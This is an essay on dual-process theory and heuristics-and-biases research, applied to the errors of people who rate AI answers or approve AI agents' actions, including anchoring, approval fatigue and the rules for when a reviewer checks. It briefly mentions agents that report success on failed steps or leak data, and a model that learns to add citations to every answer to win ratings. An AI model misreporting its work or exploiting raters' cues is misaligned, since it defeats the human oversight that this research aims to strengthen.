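# Dual-process theory and heuristics and biases as a guide to human error in overseeing AI

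## What are System 1 and System 2, and what does a person who oversees AI have to judge?

Dual-process theory holds that people think in two broadly different ways, one quick and automatic, the other slow and effortful. It is closely tied to the heuristics-and-biases programme, a body of experiments that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman started in 1969 to find out when human judgment goes wrong in a predictable direction. Both matter for AI because people still have to judge what AI systems produce. These reviewers may rate a model's answers so that developers can train on the ratings, check a recommendation before acting on it, or approve or refuse an AI agent's next steps. If psychologists can predict where reviewers' judgment will fail, developers know where to look for failures and can perhaps prevent some.

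The heuristics and biases programme began with a survey at two psychology meetings in 1969, where 84 participants answered questions about how far one can trust a statistical result. Several of them had written statistics textbooks, but the group still put too much faith in small samples. Most of the mathematical psychologists among them could have worked out the right answers with a short calculation, as Kahneman and Frederick (2002) later observed in *Representativeness Revisited*, but they guessed instead.

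Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) set out the explanation that gave the heuristics and biases programme its name. People who face a hard question about a probability or a quantity often fall back on a heuristic, a mental shortcut that takes little effort. The paper describes three heuristics. With representativeness, people judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles a typical member. With availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With anchoring, they start from a value already in view and adjust away from it, usually not far enough. All three work well most of the time, but they also produce bias, which is error in a predictable direction rather than random scatter around the truth.

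To show that a judgment is biased, an experimenter needs a standard to compare it with, and the heuristics and biases programme often used probability theory. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Half the participants believed that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half believed that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer equal the odds before reading it multiplied by a factor L, which measures how much better the sketch fits engineers than lawyers. The odds should therefore be (70/30) × L with the first pool and (30/70) × L with the second. L cancels in the ratio of the two, so the odds should differ by a factor of (7/3)², about 5.4, for every sketch, and the experimenters did not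 need to know how informative any sketch was. The two groups gave essentially the same probabilities.

One sketch described Dick, a 30-year-old married man whose colleagues liked him, and contained nothing relevant to his profession. Participants put the chance that he was an engineer at 0.5, whether engineers made up 70% or 30% of the pool. Without a sketch, they correctly answered 0.7 or 0.3. They evidently understood the base rate (how common something is before any evidence about the particular case) and could use it, but stopped using it when given irrelevant evidence. Comparing the answers with and without the sketch is therefore more informative than the error about Dick alone, because it shows that a lack of knowledge cannot explain the error.

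### Fast answers and slow checks

Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article catalogued errors but didn't describe two kinds of thinking. Kahneman linked the errors to System 1 and System 2 in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), a revised version of his Nobel lecture. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, works by association and often carries emotion. People use it to read a simple sentence. System 2 is slower, takes one step at a time, demands effort and is under deliberate control, as when someone multiplies 17 by 258. Effort is the most useful sign of which system a person is using, because people have a limited supply of it. Two effortful tasks therefore disrupt each other, while effortless ones hardly interfere with anything. Psychologists use this to identify effortful abilities, by giving people a second task, such as holding several digits in mind, and seeing which abilities suffer.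 One of these is the ability to check one's own first thoughts.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer the names Type 1 and Type 2, because the fast kind covers many separate processes rather than a single system in the brain. They define System 2 by its use of working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate what they are thinking about, and by the ability it gives people to reason about hypothetical situations. System 1 needs no working memory and runs by itself once something triggers it. Speed and error often accompany System 1 but don't define it. The time a reviewer takes is therefore not enough to tell whether an approval was careless. A two-second approval may be careless, or it may rest on fast and accurate intuition, as when the chess master in Kahneman's example walks past a board and sees mate in three.

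Evans and Stanovich share Kahneman's view of how the two systems interact, which they call default-interventionist. System 1 produces a default answer to a question, and System 2 may then check and replace it or let it through. Other theorists think the two systems run in parallel and compete, and some psychologists doubt the whole division. The most important point for oversight is that the check seldom happens. Kahneman describes the monitoring as normally lax. His talk of one system monitoring another is shorthand for a prediction that people will correct fewer of their first impressions when their working memory is occupied.

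The standard illustration is a puzzle by the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat's price is $1.00 higher than the ball's. The task is to work out the price of the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Kahneman reports that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got this wrong.

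Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined the puzzle with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures the disposition to resist the first answer that comes to mind. In one, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the test-taker has to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and covers a lake on day 48, and the test-taker has to work out when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, though 24 is tempting. Of 3,428 people who took the test, most of them university students, 17 percent got all three right and 33 percent got none.

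A wrong answer does not by itself show that someone failed to check an intuition, since the person may just be bad at arithmetic. Frederick had better evidence than the error rate. The wrong answers were mostly the tempting ones, and on the answer sheets people had sometimes crossed out 10 cents and written 5, but never the reverse. People also did far better on a puzzle in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. That puzzle requires the same algebra but has no tempting answer, so most of those who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong probably had the skill to solve it.

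Frederick also asked people how many others would solve the puzzle. Those who had answered 10 cents guessed 92 percent, while those who had answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent. The people who got the puzzle wrong thought it was easier than the people who got it right did. If reviewers of AI are similar, asking them which of their approvals felt doubtful will identify few of the bad ones.

The bat-and-ball problem shows why a wrong answer goes uncorrected, but it shows less about where wrong answers come from. To explain that, Kahneman and Frederick proposed attribute substitution, in which a person who has to judge one property of a thing (the target attribute) instead judges another that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute), without noticing the swap. Representativeness is then a special case where people answer a question about probability by judging resemblance.

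A good demonstration uses a fictitious student, Tom W., described in a short sketch as orderly, rather dull and fond of science fiction. One group of participants estimated what share of graduate students belonged to each of nine fields. A second group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A third group, graduate students in psychology, learned that the sketch was based on personality tests of dubious validity, then ranked the fields by how probable it was that Tom had chosen them. Because the evidence was so weak, their rankings should have followed the size of the fields. Instead, Kahneman reports, their average rankings were almost the same as the second group's resemblance rankings (a correlation of 0.98) and correlated negatively with the estimated sizes (−0.63).

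Researchers could use this design to study oversight. They would take AI answers whose correctness they already know, ask some reviewers whether the answers are correct and others how well written they are, and measure how closely the two sets of judgments agree.

### Checking, approving and rating

The job determines what a reviewer can substitute or fail to check. Suppose a bank's loan officer judges an application using the applicant's file and a single risk score from a model, in whatever time the bank allows. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats a single prediction or risk score as the older and simpler object of oversight, where the main question is whether the output is correct. Even so, the officer's feedback is uneven. The bank finds out when a borrower she approved defaults, though perhaps a year later and in another department, but nobody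 finds out when she rejects someone who would have repaid, so she could keep making that mistake for her whole career without seeing any evidence of it.

Approving an agent's actions is messier. Suppose a programmer has asked a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, to tidy up a project. The agent stops and asks permission to delete a folder that it describes as temporary files. The programmer sees the command and the description. There is also a long record of the agent's reasoning, plans and earlier actions, but in a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the agent produces this faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. The programmer has no deadline, but the agent waits for an answer, so every minute of checking reduces the time it was supposed to save. The requests also keep coming. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue",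 in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and they cite what they call "early" evidence that people engage with coding agents mainly through System 1.

The programmer will notice quickly if the project no longer runs, but other mistakes are harder to see. An agent may leak private data, or report success on a step that failed, and the approval can still look sound afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues also report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. Relying on tests in this way is attribute substitution only if the developer answers "did it pass?" in place of "is it right?" without noticing the switch. A developer who knows that tests miss some bugs may rely on them deliberately, because reading every line would take all day.

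The rater's job is the furthest from any consequence. A rater might read a question about a tax rule and two answers from the same model, then mark the better answer. She sees only these texts unless her employer allows her to look things up. How much time she has depends on how the employer pays and how long the answers are. She may learn whether she was right on a few test items with known answers, but she is unlikely to learn of her mistakes on the rest, because nobody has an answer key for them. Where developers have the true answers, they can train the model on those directly.

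The difference between bias and scatter also matters most in rating. If each of n raters is off by a shared bias b plus independent random error of size σ, their average rating is off by b plus a random part of about σ/√n. Going from one rater to a hundred cuts the random part to a tenth but leaves b unchanged, so a model trained on the average learns to produce what the shared bias favours.

Feedback, when there is any, may help less than one would hope. Tversky and Kahneman argued that a lifetime of experience does not cure people of these errors because they do not sort their experience in a way that would reveal them. To find out whether he is overconfident, a person would have to collect all the predictions he made with 90 percent confidence and count how many came true, which hardly anyone does. A programmer who has given a thousand approvals remembers the folder he lost but does not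 know what fraction of his quick approvals were wrong.

### How the distinction entered AI alignment

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, brought these ideas into AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Since nobody can write down human values as rules, developers ask human raters many questions about which of two actions or outcomes is better, and train a model on the answers. Irving and Askell expected direct answers to such questions to reflect mainly Type 1 thinking, and wanted training to aim at a combination of Type 1 and Type 2. One way to move toward that is to ask people whether they prefer A or B in light of a particular argument, instead of just whether they prefer A or B.

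The paper reports no experiment on raters to support this expectation. Its list of reasons why people's answers go wrong is probably more lasting, because it separates bias from two other causes of error that look the same from outside. A rater may lack the knowledge, as when a question about medical malpractice calls for both medicine and law. Or the question may take more computation than a human mind can manage, like choosing a move in Go. More careful thinking helps a biased rater but does little for one who has never studied law.

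A reviewer may also miss errors because she knows that a system is right more often than she is and sensibly accepts its answers without working through each case. Each time she accepts a wrong output, she commits what researchers call over-reliance. If she overrode the system more often, she might fall into under-reliance, rejecting right outputs, and do worse overall. The record of a single wrong approval looks the same whether the cause was a bias, missing knowledge or capacity, or a reasonable decision to defer.

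Irving and Askell wanted experiments to find out how good people are as judges, mainly for debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Because language models in 2019 could not argue well enough, Irving and Askell proposed that people argue in their place, which is no longer necessary. Two of their requirements apply to any study of reviewers. The experimenter has to know the true answer in order to count errors, and the false answer has to be plausible, because otherwise reviewers will make hardly any errors.

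### What a prediction has to contain

After the fact, we can use System 1 to explain a mistake or System 2 to explain why someone avoided it, but this doesn't help us predict which will happen. If the programmer deletes the folder, we can say he was thinking fast, and if he catches the problem, we can say System 2 stepped in. Kahneman suggests asking beforehand what an impulsive person would be tempted to do in the situation, whether that conflicts with a rule the person would endorse, and how likely the rule is to come to mind in time.

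His own forecast about the bat-and-ball problem has the right form. He predicted that people who have to keep a list of words in memory while they solve it will make more errors. The condition is the memory load, and the theory also gives the direction of the errors, since most of the additional ones should be answers of 10 cents. The forecast would have failed if people under load had done no worse, or if their errors had been spread across other numbers.

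The same kind of experiment can be run with programmers. The participants would be developers who can recognise a harmful command when they have time and no other task, so lack of knowledge would not explain their errors. All of them would review the same mixture of harmless and harmful requests from the same agent, with the same information about how often it errs, but half would also do a second task that occupies working memory. If System 1 approves by default and refusal takes a deliberate check, the busy half should approve more of the harmful requests without refusing more of the harmless ones. Equal numbers of harmful approvals in the two halves would count against this prediction. So would a matching rise in refusals of harmless requests, because it would suggest more random error rather than a bias toward approval.

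## Is the two-system theory sound enough to build on?

The experiment with busy programmers would test both whether people approve more harmful requests when a second task occupies their working memory, and whether this happens because System 1 proposes an approval and System 2 fails to check it. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, and an engineer who wants fewer bad approvals from busy programmers could act on the first alone. But most situations in which people review AI are new and untested. Predicting errors in them requires an explanation that carries over from the cases psychologists have already tested, so it matters whether the two-system explanation is a good one.

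### Which biases recur when other laboratories look for them?

Anchoring is one of the best-replicated effects in psychology. The first Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 published effects with 36 separate samples totaling 6,344 people. Ten replicated consistently, including anchoring. People who first saw a high number gave higher estimates of quantities such as the height of Mount Everest than people who first saw a low one. The gap was about 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, depending on the question, compared with about 0.9 in the original experiment. Results differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between the United States and other countries, which is some reason to expect anchoring among people reviewing AI too.

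Anchoring also shows why the two claims should be judged separately. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence for the one-directional adjustment that Tversky and Kahneman used to explain anchoring. The bias is still well established, though its original explanation is in doubt. Designers can still expect a number on the screen to pull reviewers towards it, but they have less reason to think that telling reviewers to keep adjusting will help.

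Two ideas that popular accounts of System 1 and System 2 relied on have done much worse. Social priming is the claim that incidental cues shift people's attitudes and behaviour without their noticing. In the first Many Labs project, seeing an American flag did not make people more conservative, and seeing a picture of money did not make them more favourable to the existing social order. The original effects were 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations, and the new ones were close to zero. Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* presented priming as established, but he later conceded that he had put too much faith in small studies.

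Ego depletion is the claim that self-control draws on a limited store, so that one effortful task leaves people with less for the next. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) tested it in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The evidence is therefore too poor to support explaining approval fatigue as depleted willpower. By the two-hundredth request, a programmer may instead be bored, or may have learned that the requests are nearly always harmless. The finding does not undermine the prediction about busy programmers, which concerns doing two tasks at once rather than one after the other.

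The evidence for some findings is mixed. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that people look for good points when they choose between two options and for bad points when they reject one. An option with both striking good points and striking bad points can therefore be chosen more often and also rejected more often than the other. If raters did the same, asking them "which answer is better?" and "which answer is worse?" would produce inconsistent data. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) failed to replicate one of Shafir's eight scenarios. Another team then repeated all eight and found the original effect in two, the opposite effect in two and no effect in four.

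Shafir and a co-author replied that the details in the old scenarios no longer struck people as good and bad in the way the theory requires. They rewrote and pretested one scenario, and the effect returned. The reply is fair, but it means that nobody can count on the effect in a new setting without testing the materials first. The team that repeated the eight scenarios has carried out more than 120 replications of classic findings and reports a success rate above 60 percent. Its successes include hindsight bias and outcome bias (the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out). The catalogue of biases is therefore a decent place to look for reviewers' errors, provided one checks how well each bias has replicated.

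### Do fast, unconscious and biased go together?

The second claim has drawn more hostile criticism. Many psychologists have described System 1 as fast, unconscious and prone to bias, and System 2 as slow, conscious, rule-based and usually correct. If they are right, we should be able to infer a good deal about a thought's other features from any one of them. For example, an approval made in two seconds would probably also be unconscious and biased.

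Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that the features assigned to each system often don't occur together, and that two-system theories "lack conceptual clarity". Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, so there is no need for two different kinds of process. For example, a rater might apply the same rule, "prefer the answer that cites a source", slowly and with effort on her first day and instantly after months of practice.

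The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh made the most sweeping version of the attack in 2018. They considered whether a mental process is conscious, efficient (needs little attention), intentional and controllable. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, but the two-system theory allows only two of those combinations. An experienced driver changes gear on purpose and could stop, as in System 2, but hardly needs to pay attention, as in System 1. *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), a follow-up letter, restated their argument that nobody has shown these features to correlate and that there are good reasons to think they don't.

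Evans and Stanovich had already given up much of what the critics were attacking. They agree that the features on the long lists do not reliably occur together, and they call it a fallacy that System 1 is always to blame for bias or that System 2 always gives the right answer. They keep only a few defining features, chiefly whether a process needs working memory, and treat the rest as typical but not necessary. They think critics who treat every exception as a refutation are attacking a straw man, since no theorist needs the features to occur together every time.

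In 2018 Evans, Stanovich and three other researchers responded to Melnikoff and Bargh, arguing that dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy and did not require any set of features to occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a defining feature cannot predict anything unless it correlates with something else. They also quoted passages in which those researchers still described System 1 as fast and undemanding, which suggests that the longer list of features is hard to give up in practice.

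The reply about prediction seems half right. If a process needs working memory, we can predict that a second task will disrupt it. But to predict that busy programmers will approve harmful commands, we also need to find out whether spotting those commands takes working memory. It may for a beginner, but not for an engineer who has seen the same dangerous command a hundred times. "System 1" is still usable as a name for thinking that runs without working memory, but we can't tell from the name which approvals involve that kind of thinking.

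### Are people's first intuitions wrong?

*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven studies in which many of the people who solved the bat-and-ball problem had already given the right answer on their first try. The studies used a two-response method. People first gave whatever answer came to mind, against a deadline and while remembering a visual pattern, which occupied their working memory. Then they saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked. The problem used to look like the clearest case of slow thinking correcting a fast mistake, but if people solved it that way, most of those who finished with the correct answer, 5 cents, should have started with 10 cents.

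People are still bad at the puzzle. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) report two studies of people who did not already know the answer. Before any training, the groups solved between 6 and 17 percent of such problems, even with unlimited time. The dispute is about how people reach the right answer when they do.

Andrew Meyer, who has studied the puzzle with Shane Frederick, doubts that many people intuit the answer. In an interview for CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, he pointed out that participants in the two-response studies solved several versions of the problem, and that many of the "intuitive" solutions came on later versions. By then people may have been quickly applying a method they had worked out earlier.

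Data from De Neys's own laboratory partly support him. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 versions of the problem in about an hour, without feedback. Thirty-eight were wrong at both stages nearly all the way through. Another ten began wrong but found the solution within the first 20 problems. The remaining 14 finished the first problem with the right answer, but only five of them gave it as their first response. The other nine corrected themselves once or twice, then began giving the right answer immediately. So correction was the more common route to a right answer on the first problem. These numbers are small, and 17 of the 62 had seen the original puzzle and knew its answer, so even some of the five may have been remembering it.

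The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because De Neys also thinks that most good intuitions come from practice, which makes reasoning that used to need System 2 fast and easy. Boissin and colleagues showed how little practice this can take. They gave one group a few sentences explaining why 10 cents is wrong and 5 cents is right, and did the same for similar problems. In their second study, correct first responses rose by 46 percentage points in this group and by 6 points in a group that got no explanation. Afterwards, the trained group was right at both stages on 52 percent of problems and corrected a wrong first response on only 10 percent. The improvement lasted at least two months.

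De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, uses such results to challenge what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that System 1 cannot produce the answers we attribute to System 2. He also cites a large study of classic bias problems in which time pressure or a second task reduced accuracy from 62 to 52 percent. Deliberation evidently helped, but people still got most of the right answers without much of it. They may have managed to deliberate a little before the deadline, and De Neys accepts that no experiment can rule this out, since the theory doesn't specify how many seconds pass before intuition ends.

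### What makes someone stop and think?

De Neys's second objection is about logic. In the usual account, System 2 steps in when System 1's answer conflicts with a more considered one. But to notice that conflict, System 2 would already have to have worked out the considered answer, so it would need to be running before anything had switched it on. De Neys avoids the circle by putting the conflict inside System 1. A problem can prompt two intuitions of different strengths, and people start to deliberate when the two are nearly equal. If I₁ and I₂ are the strengths on a scale from 0 to 1, uncertainty is

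U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and deliberation starts when U passes some threshold. It stops when thinking has pushed the two far enough apart again.

Suppose two raters read a well-written but wrong answer about a tax rule. The first has never studied tax. Her only intuition is that the answer looks right, with a strength of 0.8, so U is 0.2. The second is an accountant who has the same impression but also a feeling, with a strength of 0.6, that the rate is out of date, so U is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, only the accountant stops to think. A third rater, to whom the answer suggests nothing either way, has a U of 1 and will deliberate, but she has nothing to deliberate with unless she can look the rule up. (The numbers are invented. De Neys offers the formula as one possible way to write the idea down.)

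More thinking therefore helps only a reviewer who has the relevant knowledge and notices that something is off. The details of the model are hard to test, because nobody has a good way to measure the strength of an intuition before seeing what the person does. The formula can fit almost any result if the two strengths and the threshold are chosen afterwards. An experimenter could avoid this problem by first testing which errors each rater can spot under time pressure, then using the results to predict which errors that rater will stop at later.

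People can notice a trick to different degrees. De Neys reviews many studies in which people who fell for a trick problem still took longer over it and felt less confident than on a version without the trick, and a few studies that found otherwise. This seems at odds with Frederick's finding that people who answered 10 cents thought the puzzle was easy, but someone can find a puzzle easy and still be slightly less sure of it than of a simpler one. The sign of doubt also seems weak. Raoelison and De Neys found that people who got the problems wrong were about 0.7 seconds slower on the first trick problem than on a control problem, and about 0.4 seconds slower on the last. Response times varied by several seconds, so this decline is only suggestive, but if doubt does fade with repetition, that would be a problem for anyone who approves requests all day.

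Even a reviewer who stops to think may use the time to defend her first answer. Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The formation and revision of intuitions*, reported 59 studies with 72,310 participants and concluded that the wrong intuition often survives whatever reflection they could induce. Nick Byrd notes in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that nearly half of the online participants stuck with 10 cents as their answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle after the experimenters told them it was wrong. Meyer said in his interview that time pressure greatly reduces the number of people who solve the puzzle, while encouraging them to take longer does very little. The simplest two-system story, in which people know how to check but don't bother, would predict a larger effect from encouragement.

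In one of their experiments, Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10, and asked another group to work out the prices from a version of the bat-and-ball puzzle. Most of the second group wrongly gave the same two numbers. Everyone was then asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone who had been given the prices thought so, but three-quarters of those who had produced them tried to argue that they did. A reviewer who checks someone else's answer may therefore have an advantage over its author, as long as she has not made the same mistake herself. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the bat-and-ball research to oversight, since nearly all of it concerns people who produce an answer, while a reviewer usually judges an existing one.

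The bat-and-ball puzzle may not even be a good example of System 1. Byrd reports that Meyer and Frederick found signs that people get 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and often know they did so. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* makes a related criticism, drawing on the psychologist Egon Brunswik. He expected intuitive answers to scatter around some value, and calculated answers to be either exactly right or wrong by a lot. When many people answer exactly 10 cents, it therefore looks more like a miscalculation than a vague impression. If reviewers' errors cluster in this way, training them to avoid the specific wrong step may work better than asking them to be less intuitive.

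### When is a shortcut a good idea?

Both rival accounts start from the idea that shortcuts are often the right choice. Gigerenzer's account, called ecological rationality, holds that a heuristic's success depends on how well it fits the environment where it is used. Simple rules can even beat complicated ones when data are scarce, because complicated rules pick up accidental patterns that do not recur.

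Gigerenzer measures the fit of a cue by its validity, R/(R + W), where R is the number of cases in which following the cue gives the right choice and W is the number in which it gives the wrong one. Suppose a rater prefers whichever of two answers cites a source. If the answer with the source is better in 80 pairs out of 100, the cue has a validity of 0.8, and she does well with almost no effort. Now suppose developers train the next model on her ratings and it learns to attach a source to every answer, good or bad. The validity of her cue could fall to 0.5, no better than chance.

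The reviewer thinks as fast or as slowly as before and has as much free working memory, so the two-system account gives no reason to expect her error rate to change. Ecological rationality predicts that it will rise sharply, and that a careful reviewer who relies on the same cue will do no better than a hurried one. It also implies that a reviewer's record with one model is weak evidence of how she will do with its successor.

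Gigerenzer's approach also predicts that people will judge probabilities better when the information is presented as counts. Suppose 1 percent of an AI system's answers are wrong, and an automatic checker flags 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. Many people would take a flag to mean that the answer is probably wrong. Counts make the mistake much easier to see. Of 1,000 answers, ten are wrong and the checker flags eight of those, but it also flags 99 of the 990 right ones, so only eight of the 107 flagged answers, or about 7 percent, are wrong. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that counts of this kind raised the share of correct solutions to such problems from 16 to 46 percent. Defenders of the two-system account can say that counts make the calculation easier, but the account did not lead anyone to expect so large a gain without more effort or more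 knowledge of statistics.

In Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's resource-rational account, people use the strategy that best balances the quality of the result against the time and thought it takes. They model anchoring as a series of small adjustments that bring an estimate closer to the truth on average, though individual steps can go in different directions. Each step takes time and helps less than the one before, so a sensible person stops early and her estimate stays biased towards the anchor. The bias should therefore shrink when mistakes have worse consequences and grow when time is more valuable.

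The same reasoning gives a rule for when a reviewer should check. If p is the chance that an output is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal it, H is the harm of approving a wrong output and c is the cost of checking, she should check when

p × q × H > c

Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 80 percent of errors, and each error that gets through takes ten hours to repair. If one output in 100 is wrong, a check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 600 = 4.8 minutes on average, slightly less than the five minutes it takes. A reviewer who approves everything will miss every error, but she is still right not to check. If the error rate doubles, a check saves 9.6 minutes on average, and she should check everything.

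The two-system account has no such tipping point. It predicts fewer checks when a reviewer is busy, but does not specify how many an unhurried reviewer should make, or how that number should change with the harm. If reviewers knew that the harm had risen tenfold and checked no more than before, that would count against the resource-rational account. The people who keep answering 10 cents after hearing that it is wrong are already a problem for it, because a check would take them only seconds. Its defenders can reply that a participant in an online study gains almost nothing by getting the puzzle right, and that in some experiments, some people left their reasoning errors uncorrected because fixing them was not worth the effort. But defenders could always make any behaviour look rational this way, by finding some further disadvantage to the alternative. To test the account on reviewers, an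 experimenter would have to fix p, q, H and c in advance, tell the reviewers what they are, and see whether checking starts near the point where it becomes worthwhile.

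## Does seeing the AI's answer first pull the reviewer towards it?

People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even if they know the number was random. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among people who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

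The number on a spun wheel contains no information about the United Nations, so people should have ignored it. But an AI's answer is usually evidence, and a reviewer who ignored it would often do worse. To show that anchoring biases reviewers of AI, an experiment therefore has to show that they move further towards the AI's answer than its accuracy justifies. Many experiments do not test this.

### Why an anchor pulls

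Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A rival explanation, selective accessibility, is that people who ask themselves whether the figure could be 65 percent think of reasons why it might be. Those reasons are still in mind when they make their own estimate.

The two explanations imply different remedies. Suppose a loan officer sees a risk score of 70 and then reads the applicant's file. If she adjusts too little from 70, she needs more time or a stronger reason to keep adjusting. If the score affects what she notices, she may dwell on a missed payment and overlook ten years of steady work, and more time with the file may not help. She would do better to read the file before seeing the score, or to look for reasons the score could be wrong. The adjustment explanation is harder to apply when the reviewer can only approve or refuse, because there is no scale to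 adjust along.

Some evidence suggests that a number or summary has a stronger pull when people see it before other information. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated quantities after reading background information, and saw an anchor either before or after that information. The researchers divided each estimate's distance from the anchor by the distance from the anchor to the true value, so a lower score means a stronger pull. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last. This fits selective accessibility, because people who saw the anchor first read everything else with it in mind. It fits less well with the idea that people start from the number freshest in their minds, since the later anchor should then have pulled harder. *First Impressions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI summaries of user reviews. The summary affected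 people's ratings more when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had the same effect in either order.

### A formula for the pull

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring on an AI as a distorted version of Bayes' rule. Let Y be the answer the reviewer is considering, D the information she has about the case and f(M) the AI's output. Her belief in Y is then

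P(Y | D, f(M)) ∝ P(D | Y)^α × P(f(M) | Y)^β × P(Y)^γ

where P(Y) is her belief before she sees either. With all three exponents equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence. Anchoring means that β is greater than 1, so the AI's output counts for too much. (Confirmation bias means that γ is greater than 1.) For a question with two possible answers, the formula becomes simpler in odds:

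odds = E^α × A^β × Q^γ

E is how many times better the reviewer's own evidence fits "right" than "wrong", A is the same ratio for the AI's output, and Q is the odds she started with.

Suppose a reviewer is checking a claim and starts with no opinion on whether it is right, so Q is 1. Her own reading favours "wrong" by 3 to 1, so E is 1/3. The AI says "right". It gives the correct verdict on 80 percent of right claims and 80 percent of wrong ones, so A is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If she weighs her own reading and the AI's answer properly, the odds that the claim is right are 4/3, a probability of 57 percent. If she counts the AI's evidence twice (β = 2), the odds are 16/3, a probability of 84 percent.

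She would accept the claim either way, so her decision would not reveal the mistake. If her own evidence had favoured "wrong" by 5 to 1, the correct probability would be 44 percent and she should reject the claim, but double counting would raise it to 76 percent. With this AI, double counting changes her decision only when her own evidence against the claim is between 4 to 1 and 16 to 1. To detect anchoring, an experimenter therefore needs cases where reviewers have a fairly good reason to disagree.

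An unbiased reviewer could also reach 84 percent if she thought the AI was right 94 percent of the time, because she would then treat its verdict as 16 to 1 evidence. The remedy for that mistake would be to tell her the AI's real accuracy. The formula also assumes that, given the truth, the AI's output is independent of the reviewer's evidence. If both rely on the same misleading detail, the formula counts that detail twice, even with β = 1.

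### Does more time weaken the anchor?

Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, using details such as absences and past failures. The workers first practised on 15 students and learned the correct answers. The experimenters told them the AI was 85 percent accurate, which was true of the practice cases. Each worker then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on the screen, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. For eight students, the experimenters reversed a correct prediction. Workers rejected 48 percent of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. They rejected only about 10 percent of the other predictions, however long they had.

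This fits the idea that people adjust too little when they are short of time, but the evidence is weak. Each of those two percentages comes from at most 94 judgments. Nobody did the task without the AI, so having more time may have improved people's predictions whether or not they were anchored to the AI's answer. The AI's predictions in the main task were also right only 58 percent of the time, and people who had heard that the figure was 85 percent had good reason to trust them too much.

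If time helps and there is only so much of it, someone has to decide where to spend it. Rastogi and colleagues start from the accuracy of the reviewer and the AI together, which is

c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − w)

where c is the chance that the AI is right, a is how often the reviewer agrees with it when it is right, and w is how often she agrees when it is wrong. Suppose ten more seconds would lower w by 20 percentage points but also lower a by 5, because she would talk herself out of some correct answers. The extra time then helps only if c is below 80 percent. Their rule is to give the least allowable time to cases where the AI is confident and all the rest to cases where it isn't. They prove that this is optimal if more time never reduces accuracy on low-confidence cases and never improves it on high-confidence ones. That is a lot to assume, and it depends on the AI's confidence being a good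 guide to its errors. Answers that are confidently wrong get the least scrutiny.

Their second experiment tested the rule with 479 people, who had 25 seconds for low-confidence predictions and 10 seconds for high-confidence ones. People could see three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people under the rule were right 37.5 percent of the time, hardly better than the roughly 36 percent in groups with constant or random time limits. People under the rule who also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high were right 43.8 percent of the time. No group saw this confidence label without the time rule, so the label alone may have caused the improvement. People who never saw the AI's prediction were right 61.8 percent of the time with the same 25 seconds, so most of the pull remained despite the extra time. Overall accuracy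 was between 61 and 62 percent in every group, including the people who had no AI.

### Judging before or after the AI

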